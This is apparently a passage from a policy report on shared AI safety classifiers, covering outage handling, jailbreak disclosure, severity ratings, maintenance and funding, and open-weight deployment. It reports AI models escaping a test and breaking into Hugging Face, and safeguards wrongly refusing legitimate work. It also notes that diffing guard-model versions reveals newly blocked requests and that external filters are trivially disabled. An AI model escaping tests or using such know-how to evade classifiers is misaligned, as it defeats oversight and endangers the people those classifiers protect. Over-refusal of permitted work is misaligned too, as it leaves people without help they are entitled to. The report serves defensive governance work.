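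Providers also need to know which version they are using. In Yang's experiment, a vendor answered 50 of 112 request batches with a different model version than the one Yang had asked for. In 36 of these batches, the only sign of the switch was a version label attached to each answer, which a provider might not think to record.

Each provider must decide whether to let requests through unchecked when the classifier does not respond (failing open) or refuse them until it returns (failing closed). If every provider fails open, an outage leaves them all unprotected at once, which gives attackers a reason to cause one. If every provider fails closed, an outage shuts down services that millions of people use, mostly for harmless purposes.

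During an outage of the shared classifier, a provider could use a small classifier on its own machines to recognise sensitive topics, refuse requests on those topics and let the rest through. It could also fall back on an older copy of the shared classifier, if the maker allows downloads. None of these options would help if the classifier kept responding but gave wrong verdicts, as Cloudflare's older software did. Regular test requests, like those that reveal a broken spam blocklist, could detect such errors.

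## How would a weakness found at one provider be fixed at the others?

When someone finds a way past a shared classifier, every provider that runs it has the same weakness, and providers with similar classifiers may have it too. Software companies have an established routine for fixing such problems everywhere. AI companies have started to build one for jailbreaks, but in 2026 many steps were missing or worked only within a small group of companies.

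### From a report to a public fix

Suppose a researcher discovers that a shared guard model allows requests for malware when they look like translation exercises. A full repair would take six steps:

1. The researcher reports the method, with examples, to someone who can act on it.
2. An assessor rates its severity, which determines how urgent the fix is.
3. The classifier's maker and the affected providers receive a private warning.
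4. The maker writes new training examples, or new policy text for a policy-conditioned classifier. It then checks that the corrected version catches the attack and still allows real translation work.
5. The maker updates a hosted classifier for everyone, or each provider installs the new version of a downloaded one.
6. The researcher publishes the finding once the fix is in place.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has coordinated responses to software flaws since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how the centre takes in reports, arranges fixes with all the affected vendors and then publishes an advisory. Traditionally, the finder said nothing publicly for a few months but could still warn other affected companies privately, and no single vendor could bury the finding.

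The fourth step is harder for a classifier than for ordinary software. A software patch usually closes one specific hole, and the vendor can rerun the attack to check. A retrained classifier may catch the reported wording but miss a variation, and it may also judge unrelated content differently. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and that disclosure programmes are therefore the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer might stop one technique quickly and remain vulnerable to the hundreds of combinations that FAR.AI's tester found. In both cases the developer needs to know the technique, so a report should describe it, not just include a bad answer.

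### Where a researcher could report a jailbreak in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper, who has found several serious ones, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. Both companies ran reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the company grade their findings against criteria they could not see.

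Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any security reporting programmes they had. Google's users could give an answer a thumbs-down, but could not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI offered an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

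The non-disclosure agreements are a particular problem for a shared defence. Anthropic's barred participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it had fixed them. OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It was unclear whether a researcher who found that the same jailbreak worked on a second company's model could warn that company under the agreement. Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But an agreement with no time limit and no exception for other affected companies can also block private warnings to them.

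Anthropic's separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 shows that a company can accept looser terms. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other vendors. Days after the model launched, the US government suspended access to it over an alleged cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic then set up the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure explains the difference between the two programmes better than the severity of the risks does. Anthropic may also have a safety reason to be stricter about weapons, because even a partial description of a jailbreak's results could be dangerous there.

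Each company also grades the severity of the jailbreaks it receives. Developers like to advertise how well their models resist testers, which gives them a reason to assign low grades. A finding that gets the top grade at one company may get little attention at another. Gleave says that companies dispute the ratings of even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and set their own timetables for fixes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this as people who report jailbreaks, and a company may sometimes fix a problem without telling them. But their complaint about secrecy is based on the programmes' own terms.

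### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation to handle jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would check who is submitting, grade each jailbreak on a scale that all the leading labs helped write, and warn every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Labs would have a limited period to fix the problem. The finder could then publish, with credit and a reward funded by the labs. The organisation would also publish figures for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how serious they are and how long fixes take.

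It could also host shared datasets for training classifiers, under tight security. Labs would then receive training examples as well as a warning, and could use them even if their classifiers were quite different.

The proposal is mainly about large labs, but a shared guard model might also protect hundreds of small services. If they downloaded the model, its maker may not know who they are. The maker would need at least a mailing list for security notices and an easy way for providers to check that they have the latest version. A hosted classifier mostly avoids this problem because its maker knows its customers.

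Developers could make some changes without waiting for a clearinghouse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, and limit secrecy to full prompts and harmful answers. They also want exceptions to that secrecy so that people who find a weakness can warn governments and other affected labs.

A first version of the reporting system already exists. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, a free tool that a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, published in July 2026. It sends reports of AI vulnerabilities into CERT/CC's existing process, which could provide a single place to report and a way to reach several vendors without creating a new institution. However, the tool is at an early stage and depends on labs choosing to respond.

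### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it was restoring access to Fable 5 after a suspension reportedly prompted by a narrow jailbreak. Companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was, so Anthropic also proposed a common way to score severity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the announcement probably one of the year's more consequential posts on AI safety. Anthropic then published a draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, in a separate post.

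The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic adds up scores on four questions:

| Question | What raises the score | What scores zero |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to an attacker's existing tools? | Expert-level results, or much faster work for experts | No gain over existing tools |
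| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | The same technique works on many targets or tasks | It works on a single vulnerability |
| How easy is it to turn into a real attack? | The AI model does most of the work | The user has to supply nearly all the skill and effort |
| How easily could an attacker obtain it? | It is public or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

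If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores are. Assessors can raise the final level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. That rule limits how far a company can play down a finding, though the company could still give low scores on the four questions.

The rating depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when no other tool could would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

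A weakness in a shared classifier could deserve different severity ratings at different providers. Exploiting it might give attackers expert help from a leading model but nothing new from a small one. A clearinghouse would need to rate the weakness separately for each model or act on the highest rating.

None of the four questions also covers how many providers are exposed. A jailbreak that works on 50 services gets the same initial score as one that works on a single service, although an assessor could use the discretion to raise it. A scale for shared classifiers should include the number of affected providers, because sharing makes a weakness worse mainly by exposing more providers to it.

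In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for software flaws. Ferreira lists its criteria as capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match the first three questions in Anthropic's draft. Common criteria would make ratings easier to compare, but companies would still have an incentive to grade their own failures leniently, so an independent assessor would still be needed. Anthropic's scale also covers only cyberattacks. For biology, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest building on existing work such as SecureBio's BioTIER.

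### What companies already share

The most developed arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which its members signed in March 2025. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum had tried private warnings before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

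In May 2026, the members taking part in the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that they may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving defences against known attacks and generating artificial training data to close known gaps. So the agreement already allows a member to turn another member's jailbreak into training examples for its own classifier.

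Outsiders can't easily judge how much this happens. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* said it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used. The Forum has since reported that members exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. It also reported using the agreement to develop test datasets for dangerous cyber and biology prompts. It has not given figures, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for public information on how much companies used the channel.

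FAR.AI's July 2026 tests suggest that sharing information is not enough. Google had been part of the six-company information-sharing agreement for about 16 months. Yet its Gemini 3.1 Pro was still cheap to jailbreak, even though other developers already used every defence in FAR.AI's minimum standard, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did even worse, was not part of the agreement.

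The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. It also explains in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that it wants to distribute tools and data that are too sensitive to publish. If those tools included a classifier, smaller companies could benefit without seeing the underlying attacks. At present, a small provider outside the Forum gets little direct help from the agreement.

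A much broader group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, began in July 2026 with Nvidia and a few dozen other companies and organisations. It aims to give people who defend computer systems open AI tools they can control. Eight days after its launch, it proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential channel for reporting security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the alliance would analyse the reports, warn affected parties and identify safeguards that keep failing in the same way. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, and the Linux Foundation published the proposal for comment.

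Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance as of 4 August 2026. Their absence is a serious gap for jailbreak reports, because they run some of the most capable models and their own classifiers. Amazon and Microsoft contribute to the alliance and belong to the Forum, so they could help connect the two groups. SAFE also mainly covers failures of AI agents in use, so it may not suit jailbreaks that researchers find in testing.

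Providers also need to share reports of false alarms, as the alliance's origins suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. Before it knew who was responsible, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight Chinese model, GLM 5.2 (SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026)). If every provider used the same classifier, a wrongful block like this would be harder to get around, so the classifier's maker should accept reports of false alarms as readily as reports of jailbreaks.

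### Passing attacks around can spread them

A dataset of working jailbreaks would be useful to criminals, and each company that receives a copy is another place it could leak from. A leak would be most dangerous before providers fix the weakness, when the attacks still work on many services.

Keeping a weakness secret also has risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers may publish their findings, and Anthropic has said that a malicious researcher might sell them if no well-paid legitimate channel exists. Attackers may also find the same jailbreak independently. It is therefore usually better to share findings, but to send each recipient only what it needs. Most providers need a corrected classifier, not the attack itself. If they share a classifier, only its maker and the assessors have to see the full examples, which is an advantage over asking dozens of companies to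 train their own.

Releasing a fix can also reveal the weakness it corrects. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a software flaw by studying the patch. Similarly, someone could compare the old and new versions of a downloadable guard model, find requests that only the new version blocks, and try them on providers that have not updated. If the provider made its new policy text public, that would be even easier to compare. Makers of downloadable classifiers therefore need providers to install urgent fixes quickly, despite the risk that a faulty update will reach all of them.

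### Legal reasons to keep quiet

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that a company's records of a weakness could help people who sue it for negligence, and they suggest this may be why some companies do not answer reports. They point out that OpenAI supported, and later stopped supporting, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI. That shows concern about liability, but it does not show that anyone ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Ignoring a report is also risky, because the finder keeps a copy and could later show that the company was warned.

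The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information about a weakness if sharing it automatically requires them to report it to a regulator, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports. The Forum's members would have to file those reports and so have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but the concern is reasonable for weaknesses that have not yet caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also includes voluntary channels and clearer legal rules among the choices that designers of incident reporting systems should consider.

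Competition law is another concern, because the companies that would exchange data are rivals. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance, but doesn't explain how. Sharing cyber threat information is a similar activity, and in a 2014 policy statement the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that it was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. Such information is usually technical, unlike prices or business plans.

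That reasoning seems to fit jailbreak examples and corrective training data well, although the statement was not written for AI classifiers. It fits less well if rival companies agree on which customers to refuse, or all agree to use one company's classifier and shut out its competitors. An exchange would face less legal risk if it shared technical findings, let each provider decide how to respond, and admitted smaller companies on fair terms.

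## Who would maintain shared classifiers and decide what they block?

A shared classifier needs someone to retrain it, test it and warn its users when something goes wrong. The most instructive precedent is Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and will close it on 31 December 2026.

### The rise and closure of Perspective API

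Perspective takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1 in about a tenth of a second. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Researchers also came to depend on it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to remove toxic text from language models' training data, and 61 to test language models.

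Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool and that Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. Both are reasonable grounds for ending the service, but they have little to do with how many people still rely on it. Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement.

Some of the problems began long before the closure. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make people leave a discussion". That definition is contested, since other researchers have found that removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. Jigsaw's labellers also followed a looser rule and could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone. Users could not change the definition, and many used the score to detect hate speech or political incivility, which are different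 from toxicity as Jigsaw defined it. On tweets from the US Congress, no score threshold gave an F1 above 33% for detecting incivility.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. It announced updates in an online group but said the group could not cover all of them. In 2023 other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The update also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Retraining was sensible because slurs and coded language change, but without version numbers researchers could not tell whether a language model had improved or the classifier had changed. After the closure, nobody will be able to rerun the old tests.

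An AI provider has less need than a researcher to reproduce an old score. But if its refusals double overnight, it needs to know why, and a court might ask years later why it allowed a particular request. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be no better.

To preserve some of the record, they have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, and they ask Jigsaw to publish its model versions and labelling instructions. They also set ten requirements for a successor. The five technical ones are:

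- fixed versions that people can cite
- a stated scope
- attention to context
- scores that reflect how far people disagree
- separate results for each language

The other five concern governance. The tool should be independent of any vendor and of the systems it evaluates, and open to inspection. Its makers should define toxicity together with the people affected, submit to regular outside audits, and raise money from several institutions so that the service can continue if one withdraws. As a first step, Hartmann and colleagues call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding.

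A similar handover worked in 2022, when Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons. But Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate what a successor to Perspective would cost, and they say no durable way of funding one exists. They also demand open training data, which would be impossible for weapons or child abuse material. Auditors would need controlled access to that material instead.

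### Four kinds of maintainer

A company, a nonprofit, an industry body or a government could maintain shared classifiers and decide what they block. These organizations differ in who pays for the work and in how easily they can stop doing it.

| Maintainer | Who pays | Why it would continue | Who decides what to block | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The company or its customers | It uses or sells the classifier | The company, unless the classifier reads each provider's policy | A hosted service ends; downloaded copies still work but get no updates |
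| Nonprofit | Donors and partner companies | Its mission, while the money lasts | Its board, or each provider | Others can continue open-source work if they have the staff |
| Industry body | Member companies | Members want to protect their reputations and avoid stricter laws | The members, probably led by the largest | The remaining members must share the cost |
| Government | Taxpayers | Public safety, subject to political change | Officials, within legal limits | Providers lose both the funding and any secret expertise |

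Of the possible maintainers, a company can withdraw its service the fastest. In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that screened content for clients including GoFundMe and Zendesk. Twitter cut off those clients 30 minutes after announcing the purchase, according to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding it needs* (2025). Discord, another customer, had to build its own safety system from scratch.

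Publishing a classifier's weights prevents this kind of sudden loss. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of the file, but publishing it does not oblige anyone to improve it. OpenAI gives no technical support to people who run its open-weight models on their own machines or through another host. It could also improve the classifiers that protect its own products without updating the public one.

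It can be hard to tell whether a published classifier is still maintained. Meta, for example, released Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) still listed it as the current version in mid-2026. Meta seems to have gone more than a year without replacing it, while attackers kept developing new jailbreaks. It is unclear whether Meta has stopped work on Llama Guard or is only slow to update it. Providers that downloaded the weights can keep using it, but those that rented it through a reseller can lose access, as when LLM Gateway deactivated it on 29 March 2026.

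### ROOST and its funders

Discord's experience with Smyte helped lead to ROOST, which launched in February 2025 with Discord's chief legal officer, Clint Smith, as board chair. ROOST began at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. Its founding partners include OpenAI, Google, Discord, Roblox, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several foundations. ROOST (2025) announced that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years, or just under $7 million a year for all its projects.

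Discord donated Osprey to ROOST. Osprey is a rules engine that detects abuse as it happens, and Bluesky and Matrix now use it too. ROOST bought the code behind its review tool, Coop, from a start-up. It has also revived abandoned projects and built new tools (François, 2025, *ROOST in Review*).

ROOST distributes guard models through its Model Community, a library and discussion group, but AI companies build and train them. Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee* lists plans for 2026 that include sample policies for particular harms and connections to classifiers that users want. Shen adds that many users had pleaded for an openly licensed classifier for new child abuse images, which ROOST was not building. OpenAI has since provided a free one, but only as a hosted service. ROOST is therefore a good distributor of guard models and a possible home for abandoned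 ones, but it has not yet shown that a nonprofit can keep a classifier up to date against attackers.

ROOST's links with AI companies bring expertise and a possible conflict of interest. OpenAI's head of safety products sits on the committee that guides ROOST's technical work. A Roblox engineer co-chairs the committee with ROOST's technology chief, who previously ran safeguards at Anthropic. In *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance*, François names a board that includes a Google employee, the president of Mozilla and Taiwan's first digital minister. François says the board will protect ROOST's independence.

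A bad result for a funder's product would be a hard test of that independence. The article François co-wrote on the racial gap in OpenAI's image classifier is mildly encouraging, although OpenAI had already published the figures and the article praised it for doing so.

### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the newest candidate for an industry body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with the other two, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

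The reported plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a frontier AI standards body do not mention shared classifiers. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce these standards. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, adds that the body would define how companies should carry out their existing safety promises.

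The Authority could still oversee safeguards indirectly. A test before release may cover a model together with its classifiers, and a certified auditor could examine a classifier that many providers use. The Authority would then set the level of protection a shared classifier must provide, and somebody else would build and maintain the classifier.

The Authority's membership is a bigger obstacle. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will make it harder for such competitors to enter the market or influence the rules. Small companies that host other companies' models have the most to gain from a shared classifier, but they would probably have little say in a body designed by three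 large companies.

### What a government could do

A government can fund a classifier from taxes, so it does not have to persuade each provider to contribute. It may also have knowledge that companies lack, as the National Nuclear Security Administration did. But its funding could still fall short. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, already tests some advanced models, but according to 李, some people planning the Standards Authority doubt that the Center has the resources to test such models fully, let alone maintain a classifier for everyone.

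Political control is a more serious worry. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic has already put the partnership behind the nuclear classifier in doubt. In early 2025, Platformer relayed reports that the US government had ordered the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children to remove references to LGBTQ+ people or risk losing funding. A government with similar leverage over a shared classifier could, without passing a law, influence what millions of people may ask an AI model.

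The case for government involvement is therefore strongest for weapons, where officials hold much of the necessary knowledge and few people dispute that AI models should refuse to help. For hate speech or political content, it would be safer for a government to pay for independent testing and leave the rules to others.

### A common classifier with local rules

A policy-conditioned classifier partly separates maintenance from control, because one organisation can maintain the model while each provider writes its own rules. ROOST already divides the work this way, supplying tools and leaving content rules to the platforms.

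In March 2026 OpenAI published teen-safety policies through the ROOST Model Community. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. A provider can paste a policy into gpt-oss-safeguard or another reasoning model, with or without editing it first. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls the policies a starting point and says they do not include all of the company's internal rules. Two outside groups, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised OpenAI on the policies, and everyone.ai has also written its own policy on problems such as teenagers relying too much on AI.

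Even if every provider edited the policies, they would still share the model and whatever it learned in training. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, describes two projects from a December 2025 workshop that looked for influences a provider cannot remove by editing its rules. One tested whether gpt-oss-safeguard would call controversial statements "good" when it had no policy to apply, and the other tested policies written in languages other than English. In Alibaba's tests, guard models often misapplied familiar categories after the policy had changed them, so editing the policy gives a provider only partial control over what it blocks.

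Many providers will probably not edit the policies much. OpenAI says that even experienced teams struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, and a small company without a policy specialist has good reason to use the published text unchanged. OpenAI's wording could then determine what teenagers can read on hundreds of apps, although nobody has to adopt it. A published, editable policy is still better than a classifier with a fixed taxonomy chosen by one company, because parents and critics can read the policy and a provider can change a sentence it disagrees with. But whoever writes the default text should consult widely and explain each revision, much as Hartmann and colleagues recommend for definitions of toxicity.

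### Who answers for a wrong refusal?

Suppose a teenager writing a school report on anorexia asks a study app how the illness affects the heart. The app refuses because the shared classifier flagged the question under the policy on harmful body ideals. The policy may have been too broad, or the classifier may have misapplied a clear policy. The provider may also have chosen to block flagged questions instead of answering with a link to a helpline.

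OpenAI says that developers decide how, if at all, to use gpt-oss-safeguard's conclusions. Likewise, an administrator who chooses a spam blocklist is responsible for the mail it blocks. The provider should therefore be accountable to the student. It chose the policy and the response, and only it can reverse the decision quickly.

However, the provider cannot correct an error in the classifier itself. If the maker accepts no responsibility for such errors, the same student could get the same refusal from every app that uses the classifier. A workable appeals system would need two levels:

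1. The student asks the app to reconsider, and the provider's staff or a second model checks the question against the policy. If the refusal was wrong, the provider answers the question and rewords the policy if that was the cause.
2. If the policy was clear and the classifier misapplied it, the provider sends the example to the maintainer, after removing personal details. The maintainer adds it to the tests for the next version and tells other providers about the problem.

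For this to work, the provider has to tell the user when a safety check caused a refusal, and record which policy and classifier version it used. The maintainer should also accept complaints directly from users, because a provider that gets few complaints may not notice a pattern across many services.

Reviewing appeals takes staff time. One team at the December workshop built an AI assistant to help reviewers handle appeals, which might make them affordable for small providers. When a request involves weapons, the provider often won't be able to explain a refusal fully without helping attackers, so a scientist may have to prove who they are before anyone reconsiders the refusal.

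### Why each provider would rather others paid

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A downloadable classifier fits this description well. Everyone who uses it gains from its upkeep, including those who pay nothing, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

Suppose a well-maintained classifier is worth $50,000 a year to each of 100 providers and costs $2 million a year to maintain. The total gain is $5 million, so the work is worth doing. If all the providers shared the cost equally, each would pay $20,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. But a provider that withheld its $20,000 would reduce the maintenance budget by only 1%. If the benefits fell in proportion, that provider would lose $500 and save $20,000. If enough providers withhold their share for this reason, the classifier won't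 be maintained.

If *n* providers each gain *b* from a classifier that costs *C* to maintain, maintaining it is worthwhile when *nb* is greater than *C*, but a single provider will pay the full cost only when *b* is greater than *C*. This helps explain why large companies have supplied most of the free classifiers. A company with enough use for a classifier can pay for it and let everyone else benefit, but when its own need shrinks, the service may end even if the total benefit is still large. Perspective's closure fits this pattern, although Jigsaw has not published what the service cost or what Google gained from it.

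A free classifier can be used very widely. Chang and colleagues report 90.5 million downloads in a month for a single open classifier that detects explicit images. That overstates the number of users, since automated systems may download the same file many times, but no user had to contribute anything. ROOST welcomes organisations that run Coop without telling it, and says this is how a public good should work. This is right for access, but ROOST cannot ask users it doesn't know about for money. Some users do contribute in other ways, and more than 50 people have given Coop code, documentation, bug reports or reviews.

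The simplest way to make providers pay for a shared classifier is to host it and charge for access, but then the poorest providers lose protection. A maintainer could charge large companies and give small ones free access. It could also ask for funding pledges that take effect only when enough companies have signed, so that a company that refuses risks having no service at all. ROOST's partners have made a looser commitment of this kind by agreeing to use its tools and contribute code.

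Even if providers struck a perfect bargain, they would probably raise too little money, because much of the benefit goes to people outside the bargain, such as the possible victims of an attack. Foundations and governments therefore have a good reason to pay part of the cost. However, grants usually end while the classifiers still need maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues also blame academic incentives, since universities tend to treat upkeep as a service task and reward it less than new research.

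### What upkeep involves

Training the first version can be quick once the data exists, as it was for HaloGuard, but a maintainer then has continuing duties:

- Version numbers. Every release needs a fixed number that a provider can keep using until it chooses to change. EleutherAI, which maintains a widely used set of AI tests, raises a test's version number after any change that makes old and new results incomparable, and records the date and reason. Shared policies need the same treatment, because a reworded rule can change verdicts as much as a new model can.
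- Published error rates. These should cover each version, language and type of harm, including false alarms. They should also state how common harmful examples were in the test, since precision depends on it.
- Regression tests. Before each release, the maintainer reruns a fixed set of labelled examples and counts the verdicts that changed. A version that corrects 300 old errors and makes 290 new ones will look slightly better on average, but some providers may depend on the 290 cases it now gets wrong.
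- Appeals and security reports. Somebody has to read them, reply within a stated time and decide which ones justify an urgent update.
- Notice before closure. Blocklist operators recommend at least a month. Jigsaw was still accepting requests for access in February 2026 and promised to keep Perspective running until the end of the year, so users had at least ten months. A good closure also includes a handover, in which the maintainer gives the weights, tests and documentation to another organisation or publishes them where that is safe.

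A provider could ask for these commitments in a contract before it adopts a hosted classifier. A free download usually comes without a contract, so a nonprofit such as ROOST could help by keeping old versions, running the regression tests and publishing the results, even if a company still trained the classifier.

### Making it easier to switch

Providers depend less on a maintainer if they can replace its classifier quickly. At present, most guard models have their own input formats and return verdicts in different ways, so switching means rewriting software. Mozilla.ai, a company that builds tools for AI developers, has released any-guardrail, which handles these differences behind one interface. According to *Introducing any-guardrail*, a developer can try another guard by changing the guard's name in the code and supplying any settings it needs. The first version covered open guards,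 and Mozilla.ai planned to add closed ones.

A common interface would have helped Smyte's customers only if they had already chosen and tested a replacement. Two guards with the same interface can still differ in what their categories and scores mean, and *Introducing any-guardrail* acknowledges that a guard's categories often do not fit a company's own product. A provider that wants to be able to switch guards should therefore keep a private set of labelled examples and a plain-language version of its policies, and run a second guard on a sample of traffic before it needs one.

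## What can external safeguards do for open-weight models?

A provider that can easily replace its guard model can also switch it off. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model, rather than its developer, controls which checks surround it.

### Three ways to run the same model

| Who runs the model | Who can install an external classifier | Who can remove it | Would anyone notice? |
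|---|---|---|---|
| A hosting company, for its customers | The host | The host | Customers or outside testers might |
| A business, in its own product | The business, and also the host if it rents the model | Each can remove its own | Users or the host might |
| A person, on private machines | That person | That person | Almost certainly not |

The host is the most useful point of control. Every request passes through its machines, so one classifier can cover many customers and every model it offers. The host also knows which account sent a request and can suspend that account.

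Hosts matter especially for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026, has about 3 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Most users will therefore go through a host, although a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines and run it without one. Smaller models already run on ordinary computers, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that compression is moving more capable models onto them.

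A host could drop its classifier without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored seven hosting companies on transparency, and six met three of the four criteria. The main gaps were in disclosing changes to the models, such as storing the weights at lower precision. Hosts that do not fully disclose changes to a model may not announce changes to a classifier either.

Customers could check that a host is still running the classifier by sending regular test requests, but the model's own training might make it refuse them even if the classifier were gone. For a better test, the classifier's maker could publish a harmless phrase that the classifier always flags, just as spam blocklists always list one dummy address for testing. This would reveal an accidental failure, but a dishonest host could block the phrase and check nothing else.

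Hardware may provide stronger proof. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and produce a cryptographic certificate showing which code ran there. A host could use this to prove that requests went through a particular classifier. Ansari estimates that such certificates for AI models are two to three years away, because the parts exist but none of the four large vendors in the study offers them with its AI service.

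When a business runs an open-weight model itself, no outside provider checks that it uses a safety classifier. An engineer might switch the classifier off to speed up a slow page. The product would seem to improve, and few users would complain about getting fewer refusals. If the business rents the model from a host that runs its own classifier, the business can't switch that classifier off.

A private user can run the model without the classifier, because the classifier is a separate program. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes external filters as worth releasing alongside open weights but "trivial" for users to disable. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) draws the same conclusion about any control on a model's inputs and outputs.

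*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes how people who run models locally depend on Hugging Face, a site that distributes models, and on the default settings of common software. Those defaults could include a guard model. Many ordinary users would probably leave it on, which would help a parent or a school, but anyone could turn it off.

### What honest providers gain

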